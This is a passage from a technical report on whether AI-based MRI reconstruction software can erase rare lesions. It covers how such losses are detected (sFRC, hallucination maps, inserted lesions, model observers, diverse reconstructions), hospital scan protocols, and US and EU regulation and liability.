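The comparison with 94 metastases used reduced resolution in both directions of the image, although only one of them affects the scan time. Keeping full resolution in the other direction would have produced sharper images in practically the same time, and might have led to fewer missed tumours.

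The shoulder study is the clearest of these cases because it kept the other settings constant, but it does not prove that the network removed anything. At 4× acceleration, the trace of a thin tear may have been too weak for any method to recover. Comparing the network with compressed sensing or parallel imaging at the same acceleration would show whether it did better or worse.

Other studies isolate the network's effect by reconstructing the same data in two ways. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* did this for breast scans, using Deep Resolve Boost and a companion tool that sharpens the image. The AI version had less noise and the readers found it clearer, while the measured contrast hardly changed. Both versions came from one scan, so differences in movement or scan settings can't explain the result. But the scan was not shortened for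 the study, and the software could behave differently with the poorer data of a fast scan.

To separate the causes completely, researchers would need four images of each patient, which they can make from two scans:

| | Conventional reconstruction | AI reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scan | the reference | effect of the network on good data |
| Fast scan | effect of the scan settings | the product as hospitals use it |

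If a lesion is visible in conventional reconstructions of both the standard and fast scans but missing from the AI reconstruction of the fast scan, the network removed it. If the lesion is already missing from the conventional reconstruction of the fast scan, the scan settings caused the loss, and the hospital should change them before blaming the software. Husain and colleagues acknowledge that they had no fast scan without AI, so they could not tell how much SubtleMR had helped or harmed the results.

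Some lesions would fall between these outcomes. In the fast scan with conventional reconstruction, noise may obscure a small metastasis so much that a radiologist can neither see it nor rule it out. If the AI reconstruction then shows clean, normal tissue, the scan lost the information, but the network removed the noise that made the loss visible.

A further standard scan would make the comparison even fairer, because very small lesions can show up on one standard scan but not another if the patient lies at a slightly different angle or the contrast agent has had more time to spread. The later standard scan provided this check for the micrometastases. Studies with only one standard scan per patient lack it, so they may attribute a missing lesion to the fast scan when a second standard scan would have missed it too.

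## Can a missing abnormality be detected, or its loss prevented?

The most direct way to find an erased abnormality is to compare the reconstruction with a full scan of the same patient. Developers can do this before a product goes into use, but a hospital that has replaced the full scan with the fast one cannot. Checks on an individual fast scan are limited to that scan's data. They can sometimes show that the data are consistent with an abnormality, but not whether the patient has one.

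### Searching for errors patch by patch

Scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), which Kc and colleagues at the FDA described in March 2026, compares a reconstruction with its reference scan in small patches. This keeps a local error from being lost in the average over the whole image. The software works as follows:

1. Cut the same square patch out of both images.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each patch and group the spatial frequencies into rings, from broad patterns to fine ones.
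3. Calculate how well the two patches agree in each ring.
4. Find the frequency at which agreement drops below a chosen level.
5. Flag the patch if that frequency is at or below a second limit, the hallucination threshold.

The agreement in a ring is

FRC = Σ f₁f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² · Σ|f₂|²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the Fourier values of the two patches, and the star marks the complex conjugate. The result is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Noise makes even two good scans disagree in the finest detail, so only disagreement in coarser patterns counts as suspicious.

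Someone has to set the patch size and both limits using known errors. For MRI, the team tuned them on one brain image and chose patches of 48 by 48 pixels, an agreement level of 0.75 and a frequency threshold of 0.16 cycles per pixel. With these settings, sFRC flags a patch if agreement between the images falls below 0.75 for patterns that repeat every six pixels or more.

The team then applied sFRC to four other brain images, all of children. They simulated single-coil scans at up to 3× acceleration and used a U-Net trained on adult scans.

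| Reconstruction | Patches flagged, of 196 |
|---|---|
| Full data | 2 |
| 2×, zero-filled | 22 |
| 3×, zero-filled | 60 |
| 3×, total variation | 42 |
| 3×, U-Net | 43 |

The U-Net repaired some of the damage from undersampling, but no more than total variation, a compressed-sensing method, did. Both left about twice as many flagged patches as a zero-filled image had at 2× acceleration.

Patches can be flagged for reasons other than hallucination. Zero-filled images contain nothing from a prior, so their flagged patches show ordinary aliasing and blur. Kc and colleagues therefore reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer and found some kind of fault in the overwhelming majority. The faults in the U-Net images included thickened grey matter with a lost sulcus, and a missing dark spot. The team accepts that some such losses may not matter clinically.

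sFRC also missed errors, including altered sulci in one of the four brains. A simple calculation suggests that it could miss a small lesion too. Suppose a network erases a lesion and reproduces everything else in the patch perfectly. If the lesion has energy L in a ring, the other anatomy has energy B, and the two are unrelated, agreement in that ring falls from 1 to √(B/(B + L)). It drops below 0.75 only if L is more than 78 per cent of B. A faint lesion beside the strong edge of a ventricle would rarely reach that level.

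Checking neighbouring slices helps catch errors that sFRC misses. In a test on CT images, sFRC missed several errors in one slice but flagged the same regions in nearby slices. Whole-image scores again revealed little in this test. A newer network had higher PSNR and SSIM than an older one, yet sFRC flagged 901 of its 12,032 patches, compared with 787 for the older network. Some of the additional flags may be false alarms. Nobody has yet measured how often sFRC raises false alarms or misses errors, which would require experts to label a large set of patches.

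### Hallucination maps

The known errors that Kc and colleagues used to tune sFRC for MRI came from a hallucination map, a method that Bhadra and colleagues developed to separate errors caused by the prior from other errors. It uses the division of an image into a measured part and a null-space part. For a reconstruction x̂ and a true image x, the two maps are

measurement-space map = A⁺Ax̂ − A⁺y

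null-space map = (I − A⁺A)x̂ − (I − A⁺A)x

The null-space map is left blank at any pixel where the reconstruction has no null-space content. In the four-pixel example, suppose a network returns (6, 5, 5, 5) for a patient whose true image is (5, 5, 6, 5). The measurement-space map is blank because the output fits the readings. The null-space map is (1, 0, −1, 0), which marks both the invented spot and the erased one.

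The measurement-space map needs only the raw data, so a scanner could compute it for every patient, but a good data-consistency step already removes the errors it shows. The null-space map shows the errors that matter most here, but computing it requires the true image.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated single-coil brain scans at 3×. A U-Net hallucinated less than total-variation reconstruction on images of adults similar to those in its training set, but it lost this advantage on images of children from other scanners. One false structure appeared in an ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, because it came from a simulated fault in the measurements rather than from the prior.

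A raw map contains many small differences, so the team added a processing step that keeps the strongest 5 per cent of values and then discards regions of fewer than 100 pixels. The processed map shows where a network's errors are largest, but not whether they are large, since every image has a strongest 5 per cent. It can also miss errors involving small lesions, because a circle of 100 pixels is about 11 pixels across and an isolated error much smaller than that can be discarded. Bhadra and colleagues offer these settings only as an example. The calculation also requires an exact mathematical description of the scanner, which independent testers often lack.

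### Can the design of the software prevent hallucinations?

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt et al.) reviews ways to make hallucinations less common. One design lets the network alter only the null-space part of the image, which the scanner did not measure. This protects what the scanner did measure of a lesion, but the network can still invent or erase the rest, and it cannot remove noise. A softer constraint allows noise removal but gives weaker protection. Developers can also add noise during training, or retrain a network on features it has missed or on more varied scans.

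The review concludes that none of the methods it covers prevents hallucinations. As an example from real patients, it cites a 2024 report by Bosbach and colleagues in which AI reconstruction added a false separation of cartilage to a joint scan. The review also argues that counting errors is not enough, because a network could make fewer harmful errors than the method it replaces and still leave patients worse off. Doctors recognise the old method's errors and work around them.

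Granstedt and colleagues recommend testing how well people or programs perform a medical task with the images, such as finding a lesion. Such a test can use diagnoses confirmed by later follow-up, but these are scarce for rare diseases. Researchers can instead insert artificial lesions, whose position and size they know exactly.

### Inserted lesions

Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, added a small blurred disk to the raw data of fastMRI brain scans. They then deleted lines of the data to simulate faster scans and reconstructed the images with a U-Net trained on 4,000 images without such disks. Four people who were not radiologists each judged 200 pairs of images at each scan speed. One image in each pair had the disk at its centre, and they had to choose which one. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

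| Stated acceleration | True acceleration | SSIM | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1× | 1 | 94.5% |
| 2× | 1.9× | 0.901 | 92.8% |
| 3× | 2.7× | 0.910 | 79.9% |
| 4× | 3.5× | 0.825 | 77.6% |
| 5× | 4.2× | 0.805 | 67.6% |

The stated and true figures differ because the scanner always measures the centre of k-space in full. SSIM was slightly better at 3× than at 2×, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen 3×. But people found the disk much less often at 3×. Assuming they guessed whenever they could not see it, they saw it in about 86 per cent of the pairs at 2×, 60 per cent at 3× and 35 per cent at 5×.

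These percentages do not apply directly to patients. Herman and colleagues chose a disk faint enough to reveal differences between accelerations, and unlike radiologists, the viewers knew exactly where to look. The U-Net had no data-consistency step. The viewers also did not see images made without the network at the same acceleration, so the missing data, rather than the network, may have caused the loss.

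### Model observers

Showing people thousands of image pairs is slow, so researchers sometimes use a program called a model observer to look for the lesion instead. In *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction*, O'Neill, Valdez and colleagues (2022) describe theirs as the first to track human detection in undersampled MRI.

Their program looks at the image through a few filters, each of which responds to detail of a certain size, roughly as human vision does. This reduces the image to a short list of numbers, g. The program then calculates a score:

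score = wᵀ(g + n), with w = K⁻¹s

Here s is the average change that the lesion makes to the filter outputs. K measures how much those outputs vary from one brain to another, including the effect of n, random noise that makes the program make errors as often as a person does. Dividing by K gives less weight to filters whose output varies a lot anyway. The program chooses whichever of two images has the higher score.

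The researchers set the amount of noise once, so that the program's performance matched that of four people on images reconstructed without a sparsity prior at a true acceleration of 3.5×. They then added total variation, wavelet sparsity or both. The program predicted human performance well at low and moderate strengths but overestimated it at high ones. This error matters because strong smoothing removes faint lesions. The priors didn't help people much. Their detection performance stayed about level as the priors grew stronger, and then fell.

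#### Did the data lose the lesion, or did the network?

A different kind of model observer can separate these two causes. The *ideal observer* makes the best possible decision from the raw data, using the likelihood ratio

Λ(y) = p(y | lesion) / p(y | no lesion)

In the earlier example of a rare lesion, this ratio was 50. *A signal detection model for quantifying over-regularization in non-linear image reconstruction* (2020) explains that reconstruction can preserve or reduce, but not increase, what an ideal observer could detect in the data. If the ideal observer misses a lesion in the raw data, only a slower scan or a better way of measuring will help. If it detects the lesion but radiologists don't see it in the image, the problem is in the reconstruction software.

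The exact ratio is too hard to calculate for real anatomy, so Li, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods*, trained a network to approximate it. They simulated an eight-coil scanner and placed a blurred spot at random in the white matter of artificial brain images. The ideal observer's performance declined as acceleration rose from 1× to 12×, which means the data themselves held less information about the spot. At 4×, a U-Net raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.97 compared with a simple reconstruction, but did not make the spot easier to detect. In the published examples, the spot disappeared from the U-Net images at 4× and above, although the images looked much better. The approach is still preliminary. An imperfectly trained observer would put the limit too low, so some of the loss caused by the reconstruction software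 would be wrongly attributed to the data.

#### Telling one line from two dots

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, gave their model observer the harder task of telling whether a small bright feature in the white matter was a line or a pair of dots, which measures how much fine detail survives. The FDA team generated more than 430,000 artificial brain images and simulated scans at 4.9× and 16.4× acceleration. To keep the observer from outperforming people, they trained it only on kinds of features that a human reader had identified without error.

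Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0.5 for guessing. At 4.9× acceleration, the U-Net raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) from 28.4 dB with simple reconstruction to 33.9 dB, and it made features easier to tell apart at both 4 and 5 mm. But AUC was still about 25 per cent lower than with a full scan at 4 mm, and 5 per cent lower at 5 mm. In one image at 16.4×, the U-Net turned a line into something like two dots.

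The team also compared the program with four trained readers who were not doctors. The two agreed to within the margin of 10 percentage points that the team had set in advance. The reader test covered only features of 5 to 8 mm, however, so nobody checked the largest loss, at 4 mm, against people. At 16.4×, the program and the readers also differed about the benefit of the network:

| Correct answers at 16.4× | Simple reconstruction | U-Net |
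|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 89% | 96% |
| Model observer | 95% | 96% |

The network evidently helped people more than the program's results suggested. A model observer can therefore underestimate a network's benefit as well as overestimate it.

Inserted lesions are especially useful for studying rare abnormalities because researchers can make as many as they like. They could vary a lesion's size, contrast and position to find when it disappears. But the tests above used disks, spots and lines, so they measure the loss of small bright features and provide little evidence about whether an unusual tumour would be lost. None of the tests included a commercial product.

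### Uncertainty maps and repeated sampling

Once a product is in use, a check has to work without a reference scan. One approach is to produce several reconstructions from the same data and see where they differ. A diffusion model can naturally produce several reconstructions. For other methods, developers can train several networks from different random starting weights. The standard deviation of each pixel across the reconstructions gives an *uncertainty map*, which is bright where they differ.

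There is some evidence that such maps could help a radiologist decide where to look twice. Küstner and colleagues trained several networks in this way on fastMRI and found the highest uncertainty in regions with abnormalities, according to *Mind the Detail* (Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). But this finding concerns labelled abnormalities in general, and does not show that uncertainty is high where a network has erased one.

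An uncertainty map shows low uncertainty where every reconstruction has lost the same lesion. This can happen if the training scans contained nothing like the lesion, and training more networks on the same scans doesn't solve it. The ventricle experiment by Iagaru and colleagues showed that repeating the calculation with new noise may not help either.

Even with a perfect sampler, the standard deviation map gives a weak signal for a rare lesion. If the lesion has probability p given the measurements, and contrast c, the standard deviation at that spot is c√(p(1 − p)). For the rare lesion with a probability of 4.8 per cent, this is 21 per cent of the lesion's contrast. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 it is 3 per cent, which is easily lost among the ordinary differences between images.

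If each individual image has a 4.8 per cent chance of showing the lesion, a radiologist would need to look at 61 images of the same slice for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Morshuis and colleagues note that a diffusion model can take several minutes per image. At three minutes each, the 61 images would take about three hours to compute.

A realistic sample also doesn't show that the data support it. *Accelerating breast MRI acquisition with generative AI models* describes a model that reconstructed scans at up to 20× acceleration and could also produce random breast images from no k-space data.

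### Semantically Diverse Reconstructions

Morshuis and colleagues, most of them at the University of Tübingen, therefore search for different images deliberately instead of waiting for chance to produce them. Their method, Semantically Diverse Reconstructions (SDR), starts from an image made by any reconstruction method and keeps the measurements fixed while it alters suspicious regions. The steps are:

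1. Choose the regions. In the automatic version, a network trained to find abnormalities proposes boxes, and the software keeps the 75 per cent with the highest scores and removes overlapping ones. In the manual version, a doctor draws a box.
2. Make two copies of the image and add a little random noise to each.
3. Describe the contents of each box as a list of numbers, called features, using the same detection network.
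4. Change each copy so that its features move further from those of the other images.
5. Limit the total change from the original, and put the measured k-space values back.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

For two images x⁽ⁱ⁾ and x⁽ʲ⁾, the software tries to increase the distance

d = Σ ‖f(x⁽ⁱ⁾, b) − f(x⁽ʲ⁾, b)‖

where f(x, b) is the list of features for box b, and the sum runs over all boxes. In the four-pixel example, a network might return (6, 5, 5, 5). SDR could then add multiples of (−1, 0, 1, 0), which leave the readings unchanged, until it reached (5, 5, 6, 5). A radiologist who saw both images would know that the scan could not tell where the spot was.

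Comparing features instead of pixels is meant to produce changes that look like anatomy. This fails with an ordinary detection network, because a faint noise pattern can greatly change the network's features. The team therefore trained the network to ignore such patterns. Without this training, SDR found no more abnormalities than repeated sampling.

This produces three images per scan slice, the original and two alternatives, at about three seconds per image. For a series of 30 slices, the 60 alternatives would take about three minutes, so a computer could finish them while the patient was still in the scanner. Morshuis and colleagues suggest that the scanner could collect more data if the alternatives differed in an important way.

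#### How well does it work?

The team tested SDR on fastMRI+ knees with two diffusion-type methods and a VarNet. They measured *recall*, the share of labelled abnormalities that a detection network found in at least one of the three images. This network was separate from the one that guided the changes, and a detection counted if its box overlapped sufficiently with the expert's. For comparison, the team drew three random images from each diffusion-type method and trained three VarNets with different starting weights.

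For all three methods, both versions of SDR had higher recall than either a single image or three ordinary reconstructions. Average precision, which also falls when a detector raises false alarms, stayed about the same or improved. In one published example, the original image was too smooth to show a severe ligament sprain, but an alternative image showed it. These results are the most direct evidence that a check without a reference scan can recover findings that a reconstruction has hidden.

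However, it is not yet evidence about rare abnormalities. The team tested only the ten most frequent classes of finding, because the others had too few examples. The detection network that chooses the regions and guides the changes was also trained on fastMRI+. It may not draw a box around a disease it has never seen, and even if it does, the alternatives may not resemble that disease.

The manual version had another advantage in the test because the team simulated the doctor's boxes by slightly shifting and resizing the correct ones. The simulated doctor therefore always suspected the right place. In practice, a doctor has no reason to suspect anything when an abnormality has been erased.

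No radiologists took part, so we do not know how they would respond to three conflicting images. An alternative image shows that a lesion is compatible with the data, but the method, like the pasting test of Iagaru and colleagues, does not estimate how likely the lesion is. Average precision on labelled findings does not measure how many healthy people would have a lesion in one of their three images.

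### What a hospital can do now

Hospitals can reduce the risk without new software, but most of the options lengthen the scan. The table shows the approximate time for a knee examination of five series, assuming each series takes four minutes at full sampling.

| Protocol | Scan time |
|---|---|
| All five series fully sampled | 20 min |
| All five at 2× | 10 min |
| Four at 4×, one fully sampled | 8 min |
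| Four at 4×, one at 2× with parallel imaging only | 6 min |
| All five at 4× | 5 min |

Lower acceleration has the best evidence for preventing missed abnormalities. People found far more of the inserted disks at 2× than at 3×, and readers in the shoulder study missed fewer torn tendons at 2× than at 4×. Lower acceleration protects both rare and common lesions because it strengthens the trace that any lesion leaves in the measured data, and nobody has to know in advance what to look for. Going from 4× to 2× adds five minutes to the knee examination but no false alarms, and the examination still takes half as long as it would without acceleration.

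Keeping one conventional series in the protocol is a reasoned precaution. It adds one to three minutes in the example and gives the radiologist one set of images that no network has altered. The case of the vanished micrometastases supports this, since a standard scan showed them again. But the conventional series helps only with lesions it can show, so a hospital should choose the type of image that best reveals the abnormality it is most important not to miss. With post-processing tools, the unprocessed fast images can serve a similar purpose without adding scan time.

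Radiologists already compare slices and series, and doing so adds no scan time. In the two patients with false abnormalities in the temporal lobes, other series showed that nothing was there. The evidence that these comparisons can reveal erased abnormalities is indirect. sFRC detected some errors only in neighbouring slices, but it used a reference image, which a radiologist does not have. A lesion thinner than a slice may appear in just one slice, and if every series uses the same acceleration and similar software, it may be missing from several. The comparison works best when the scanner acquired the series in different ways.

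A repeat scan can settle a doubt about an image if it collects different or more complete data, but repeating the same fast series may reproduce the same error. One full knee series takes four minutes if the patient is still in the scanner. Otherwise, the patient needs a new appointment.

Automatic checks could prompt more repeat scans, but false alarms would limit their use. In the earlier example of 100,000 fast scans, the network erases a certain rare lesion in two patients. A check that raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of scans would prompt about 1,000 repeat series, or 67 hours of scanning, to find at most those two lesions. The repeats would be more worthwhile if the same check also caught many other kinds of lesion. Without such a check, a repeat scan depends on the radiologist noticing something odd, or on symptoms that a normal-looking scan does not explain.

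## What must a product show before hospitals may use it?

In the United States, the maker of MRI reconstruction software must show that the software is as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale, but not that rare abnormalities remain visible in the reconstructed images. European law requires a clinical evaluation of every device, but the public rarely sees the evaluations for this kind of software.

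### The American route

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need clinical trials. MRI scanners and their software are in class II, the middle class, where a *510(k)* application is enough for most devices. The maker picks an existing product, called the *predicate*, and argues that the new one is *substantially equivalent* to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the product for sale.

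The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Submission of Premarket Notifications for Magnetic Resonance Diagnostic Devices* (2023), lists standard laboratory methods for measuring noise, distortion and slice thickness, but gives no pass marks for them. Manufacturers propose their own, and the FDA judges them case by case.

The clinical evidence a maker needs depends largely on what it claims its product can do. A scan protocol called "Pediatric Brain" fits under a general claim to produce images. One called "Pediatric Epilepsy Foci identification" would probably count as a new claim about a disease, and the FDA believes such claims often require clinical studies. Makers of reconstruction software typically claim only that it reduces noise, sharpens images or shortens scans. These claims name no disease, so the makers avoid the rule most likely to require them to test whether a disease remains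 visible in the images.

### What the makers tested

The FDA publishes a summary written by the maker for each cleared product. The full application is confidential and may contain more tests. The table compares five of these summaries.

| Product | Year | Main test material | Readers | Small lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubtleMR | 2019 | existing patient images, number not given | number not given | average visibility of small structures |
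| GE AIR Recon DL | 2022 | 133 cases, 124 with abnormalities | 3 | visibility of lesions, not divided by size |
| GE AIR Recon DL, version for diffusion images | 2025 | 34 sets of patient images | 1 | artificial objects in 4 brain scans |
| Siemens Deep Resolve Boost, on new scanners | 2025 | number of patients not given | number not given | no separate test |
| Siemens Deep Resolve Boost, for more types of series | 2026 | more than 1,300 additional slices | number not given | no separate test |

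None of the five reports a separate result for rare lesions.

Subtle Medical's predicate for SubtleMR was a program that removes noise with wavelets and soft thresholding, the central operation in compressed sensing. In the summary, which the company Innolitics has republished, Subtle Medical calls the algorithm the key difference between the two products and concludes that it raises no new questions of safety. The different algorithm does raise a new safety question for rare abnormalities, because the behaviour of SubtleMR's neural network, unlike that of the wavelet program, depends on what its training scans contained.

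SubtleMR passed its noise test if the signal-to-noise ratio rose by at least 5 per cent on average and the rated visibility of small structures changed by no more than half a point on average. The second limit is generous, because on a five-point scale a structure could go from perfectly visible to invisible in one scan out of ten and the average would fall by only 0.4 points.

GE's 2022 study is the most informative of the five. In the summary, which Innolitics also republished, GE describes 129 patients from ten hospitals or clinics, plus four healthy people. Three radiologists compared images made with and without the network from the same raw data, so differences between scans could not affect the result. Lesions were at least as visible with the network in 123 of 124 cases. One failure in 124 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4 per cent. GE does not describe that case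 or give the sizes or types of the lesions.

The same study provides much less evidence about fast scans, because it compared a shorter scan using the network with a longer one without it in only 22 image pairs. The radiologists rated the shorter scan at least as good in all 22, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 13 per cent. They were also rating image quality, not counting lesions.

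For the later version, described in GE HealthCare's *510(k) Summary* (2025), the company came closer to testing for erasure. It inserted small synthetic objects into the raw data of four brain scans, choosing sizes and intensities that would be hard to detect. Their contrast stayed about the same and they stood out better from the noise. But GE compared the new version with the 2022 version, which is itself a neural network. If both had faded an object equally, the comparison would have shown no loss. GE also scanned six volunteers repeatedly to check a diffusion measurement, and one radiologist judged 34 sets of patient images excellent. (The FDA cleared yet another version on 13 August 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.)

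In the summary published by the FDA (2025), Siemens reports testing Deep Resolve Boost mainly with two image scores, PSNR and SSIM, and by comparing images by eye for aliasing, sharpness and noise. It trained the product on more than 25,000 slices of one common type and more than a million diffusion slices. It did not record the patients' age, sex or ethnicity, for privacy reasons, and did not divide them into clinical groups. Siemens studied 12 people for its FDA application, but only to find out whether the scanner's changing magnetic fields stimulated their nerves.

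In the FDA summary (2026), Siemens says the network's architecture makes age, sex and ethnicity irrelevant to the training data. That may be roughly right if the network learns local texture, but it doesn't show whether the training scans contained anything resembling a rare lesion. Siemens supplied sample patient images but ran no additional clinical tests to support equivalence.

### When the reference is also an AI image

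Subtle Medical's newer product, SubtleHD, shows how much a score can depend on the reference. According to the FDA summary from 2025, the test images included scans shortened by up to 80 per cent. The company calculated how much its software improved them, using three kinds of reference:

| Reference image | Pairs | Change in PSNR | Change in SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate standard scan | 97 | −0.31 dB, not significant | +0.012 |
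| The same standard scan after processing by SubtleHD | 97 | +0.58 dB | +0.021 |
| A scanner maker's AI reconstruction of the same fast scan | 471 | +3.84 dB | +0.037 |

Subtle Medical had reasons to use the other references. Patients move between scans, and standard scans contain noise, so a good reconstruction can score poorly against a standard scan. But the largest gain was measured against another company's AI images. If that company's network had erased a lesion and SubtleHD did the same, the match would count as a success.

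SubtleHD also had a reader study. According to Innolitics, the processed images passed on noise if they were either significantly better than the originals or "not statistically significantly different". The main measure of sharpness was the visibility of small structures, apparently judged by the same rule. This rule makes small studies easier to pass. With five image pairs, for example, the test used could not reach significance even if readers rated the processed image worse every time. The SubtleHD data set was much larger, but a safer rule would require evidence that any loss of visibility is below a limit set in advance.

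The FDA accepted Subtle Medical's plan to add stronger noise removal and sharpening, so the company can make that change without a new application. It has to repeat its tests on the same data with stricter pass marks. How well this protects faint lesions depends on whether the tests can detect when those lesions disappear from the image.

### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, generally puts this software in class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. A *notified body*, usually a private company that a government has authorised, checks the maker's quality system and the technical files for a sample of its class IIa products. The maker can then put the CE mark on its product.

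The maker must also write a clinical evaluation, which assesses the evidence that the device works and that its benefits exceed its risks. The maker may rely on published studies, or on data from a device it can show to be equivalent, so a new trial is not always necessary. After the product goes on sale, the maker must keep collecting evidence and update its safety report at least every two years. The regulation requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices, so a European hospital that wants to know how a maker tested its product on small lesions may have to ask the maker or look up the American summary.

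The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI in products that a notified body must check. It classes a separate post-processing tool as "high-risk" AI. Software built into a scanner is also high-risk if it counts as a safety component, which seems likely when its failure could endanger a patient. Makers of high-risk AI will have to train and test it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, state its accuracy, and enable people to oversee it. A notified body could interpret "representative" as including small or unusual lesions, but the Act does not mention such lesions or set a minimum number of them.

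No reconstruction product has had to meet these duties yet. Under the Act as adopted, they apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly.

### What incident reports can reveal

American device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that one of their products may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Hospitals have similar duties. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE and lists recalls separately.

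These systems depend on somebody noticing a problem. In the earlier example of 100,000 fast scans, the network erased a certain lesion in two patients. Suppose that doctors go back to the earlier scan in half of such cases, and that one in ten of those reviews leads someone to suspect the software and report it. There would then be one report per million scans, although 20 patients had lost a lesion. (The two fractions are guesses, but the real ones are unlikely to be close to 1.)

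Reports are also hard to find. AIR Recon DL has the same FDA product code, LNH, as complete MRI scanners, so a search by code also returns reports about burns or faulty equipment. SubtleMR shares its code with programs that store and display images. A report may name only the scanner, especially if the hospital doesn't know which software produced the image. The database also doesn't record how many scans hospitals performed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

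Recalls are better at exposing faults that recur in a recognisable way, such as images with the wrong label or orientation. A network that erases a rare lesion may be working as designed, with no programming error for the maker to find. Technicians and radiologists would notice frequent, obvious failures, so a lack of reports and recalls is some evidence against them, but it is hardly any evidence that the network preserves faint lesions.

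### Who is responsible for a missed lesion?

A radiologist can check a program that marks suspected tumours by comparing its marks with the scan. If the program produces the scan itself, the radiologist has nothing to compare it with unless the hospital also keeps a standard series. Radiologists might still be held responsible for the tool's performance. The FDA cleared Siemens's scanners to produce images that can assist diagnosis "when interpreted by a trained physician", and Siemens describes the intended users as professionals "familiar with and responsible for the acquisition and post processing" of the images.

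In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the radiologist was as careful as a competent colleague would have been. A radiologist who read the image carefully should have a good defence if the lesion was not in it, because no colleague could have seen it either. The hospital is more exposed to liability if it chose a higher acceleration than the maker recommends. Standards for judging that choice are inconsistent. The American College of Radiology's accreditation programme sets image-quality requirements for outpatient MRI, but many countries have no clear rules on how good a scan must be for a given purpose.

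Hospitals also combine products whose makers tested them separately. Regulators approved most programs that measure the brain or search for lesions on the basis of standard scans. In one study of people with multiple sclerosis, AI-accelerated scans changed the measured volume of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, by 4 per cent on average. They changed the measured volume of the whole brain by about 1 per cent, which is about as much as a healthy brain loses in a year.

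A patient could also sue the maker. In the United States, 510(k) clearance generally does not block such a claim, as the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it also allows courts to presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

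Proof would be difficult without the raw data. An expert can compare a post-processing tool's output with the original image, which SubtleMR and SubtleHD keep. If the tool is built into the scanner, the expert needs the raw k-space data to repeat the reconstruction by another method. Hospitals often cannot access those data, and scanner makers use their own file formats.

Hospitals could keep the raw data for a few years if scanners exported them in a documented format. An expert could then check whether the network had removed a lesion that left a trace in the data. Storage is not the main obstacle, since a 4× knee series with 30 slices, 15 coils and 80 lines of 320 points takes up about 92 megabytes at 8 bytes per point.

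### Should regulators require tests on small lesions?

Supporters of the present approach can point out that hospitals have always accepted lower MRI quality in exchange for shorter scans. No regulator demands a trial each time a hospital chooses thicker slices, fewer averages or fewer series. CT departments likewise accept lower image quality to reduce the radiation dose. Most commercial tools accelerate scans by 2× to 4×, which leaves the network less missing data to fill in than higher accelerations would. Patients who are scanned sooner may also be treated sooner.

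The benefit of faster scans could outweigh the harm even if the software erases a fairly high share of lesions. Suppose that faster scans let a hospital examine 20 per cent more people, the increase that Alberta expects, and that these people would otherwise get no scan. If lesions are equally common among them, the hospital finds more lesions in total as long as the software erases fewer than one in six. The real limit is lower, because most of these people would have had a scan eventually, and a false normal result can do more harm than a wait.

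The gain in capacity also varies. In a comparison covering 7,346 examinations on ten scanners, an independent tool cut scan time by up to 53 per cent and the time patients spent in the room by up to 41 per cent. A tool that used k-space data cut scan time by up to 27 per cent and did not substantially change room time. A hospital that gains little time has less reason to accept any added risk.

This argument supports using the software, but it doesn't excuse makers from measuring what the software loses. Requiring a trial with hundreds of patients for every rare disease would be unworkable. Inserting artificial lesions into raw data is far cheaper, and GE has already done it on a small scale. A maker could insert lesions of ten sizes, each at ten contrasts, into 100 scans to produce 10,000 images. At five seconds per reconstruction, this would take about 14 hours. FDA scientists have worked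 on ways to evaluate such images, including sFRC and model observers, and Mai and colleagues also want lesions measured directly.

Artificial spots do not behave like every tumour, and a maker could train its network to preserve the shapes used in the test. Regulators could reduce these problems by keeping some shapes secret and adding real lesions copied from other scans. They would also need to require a comparison with conventional reconstruction of the same data, which GE's test with inserted objects lacked.

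Makers could report more than a pass or fail by publishing the smallest and faintest objects that remain visible at each acceleration, next to the figures for a full scan. A hospital could then choose 2× when looking for tiny brain metastases and 4× for an examination where only larger findings would change the treatment.
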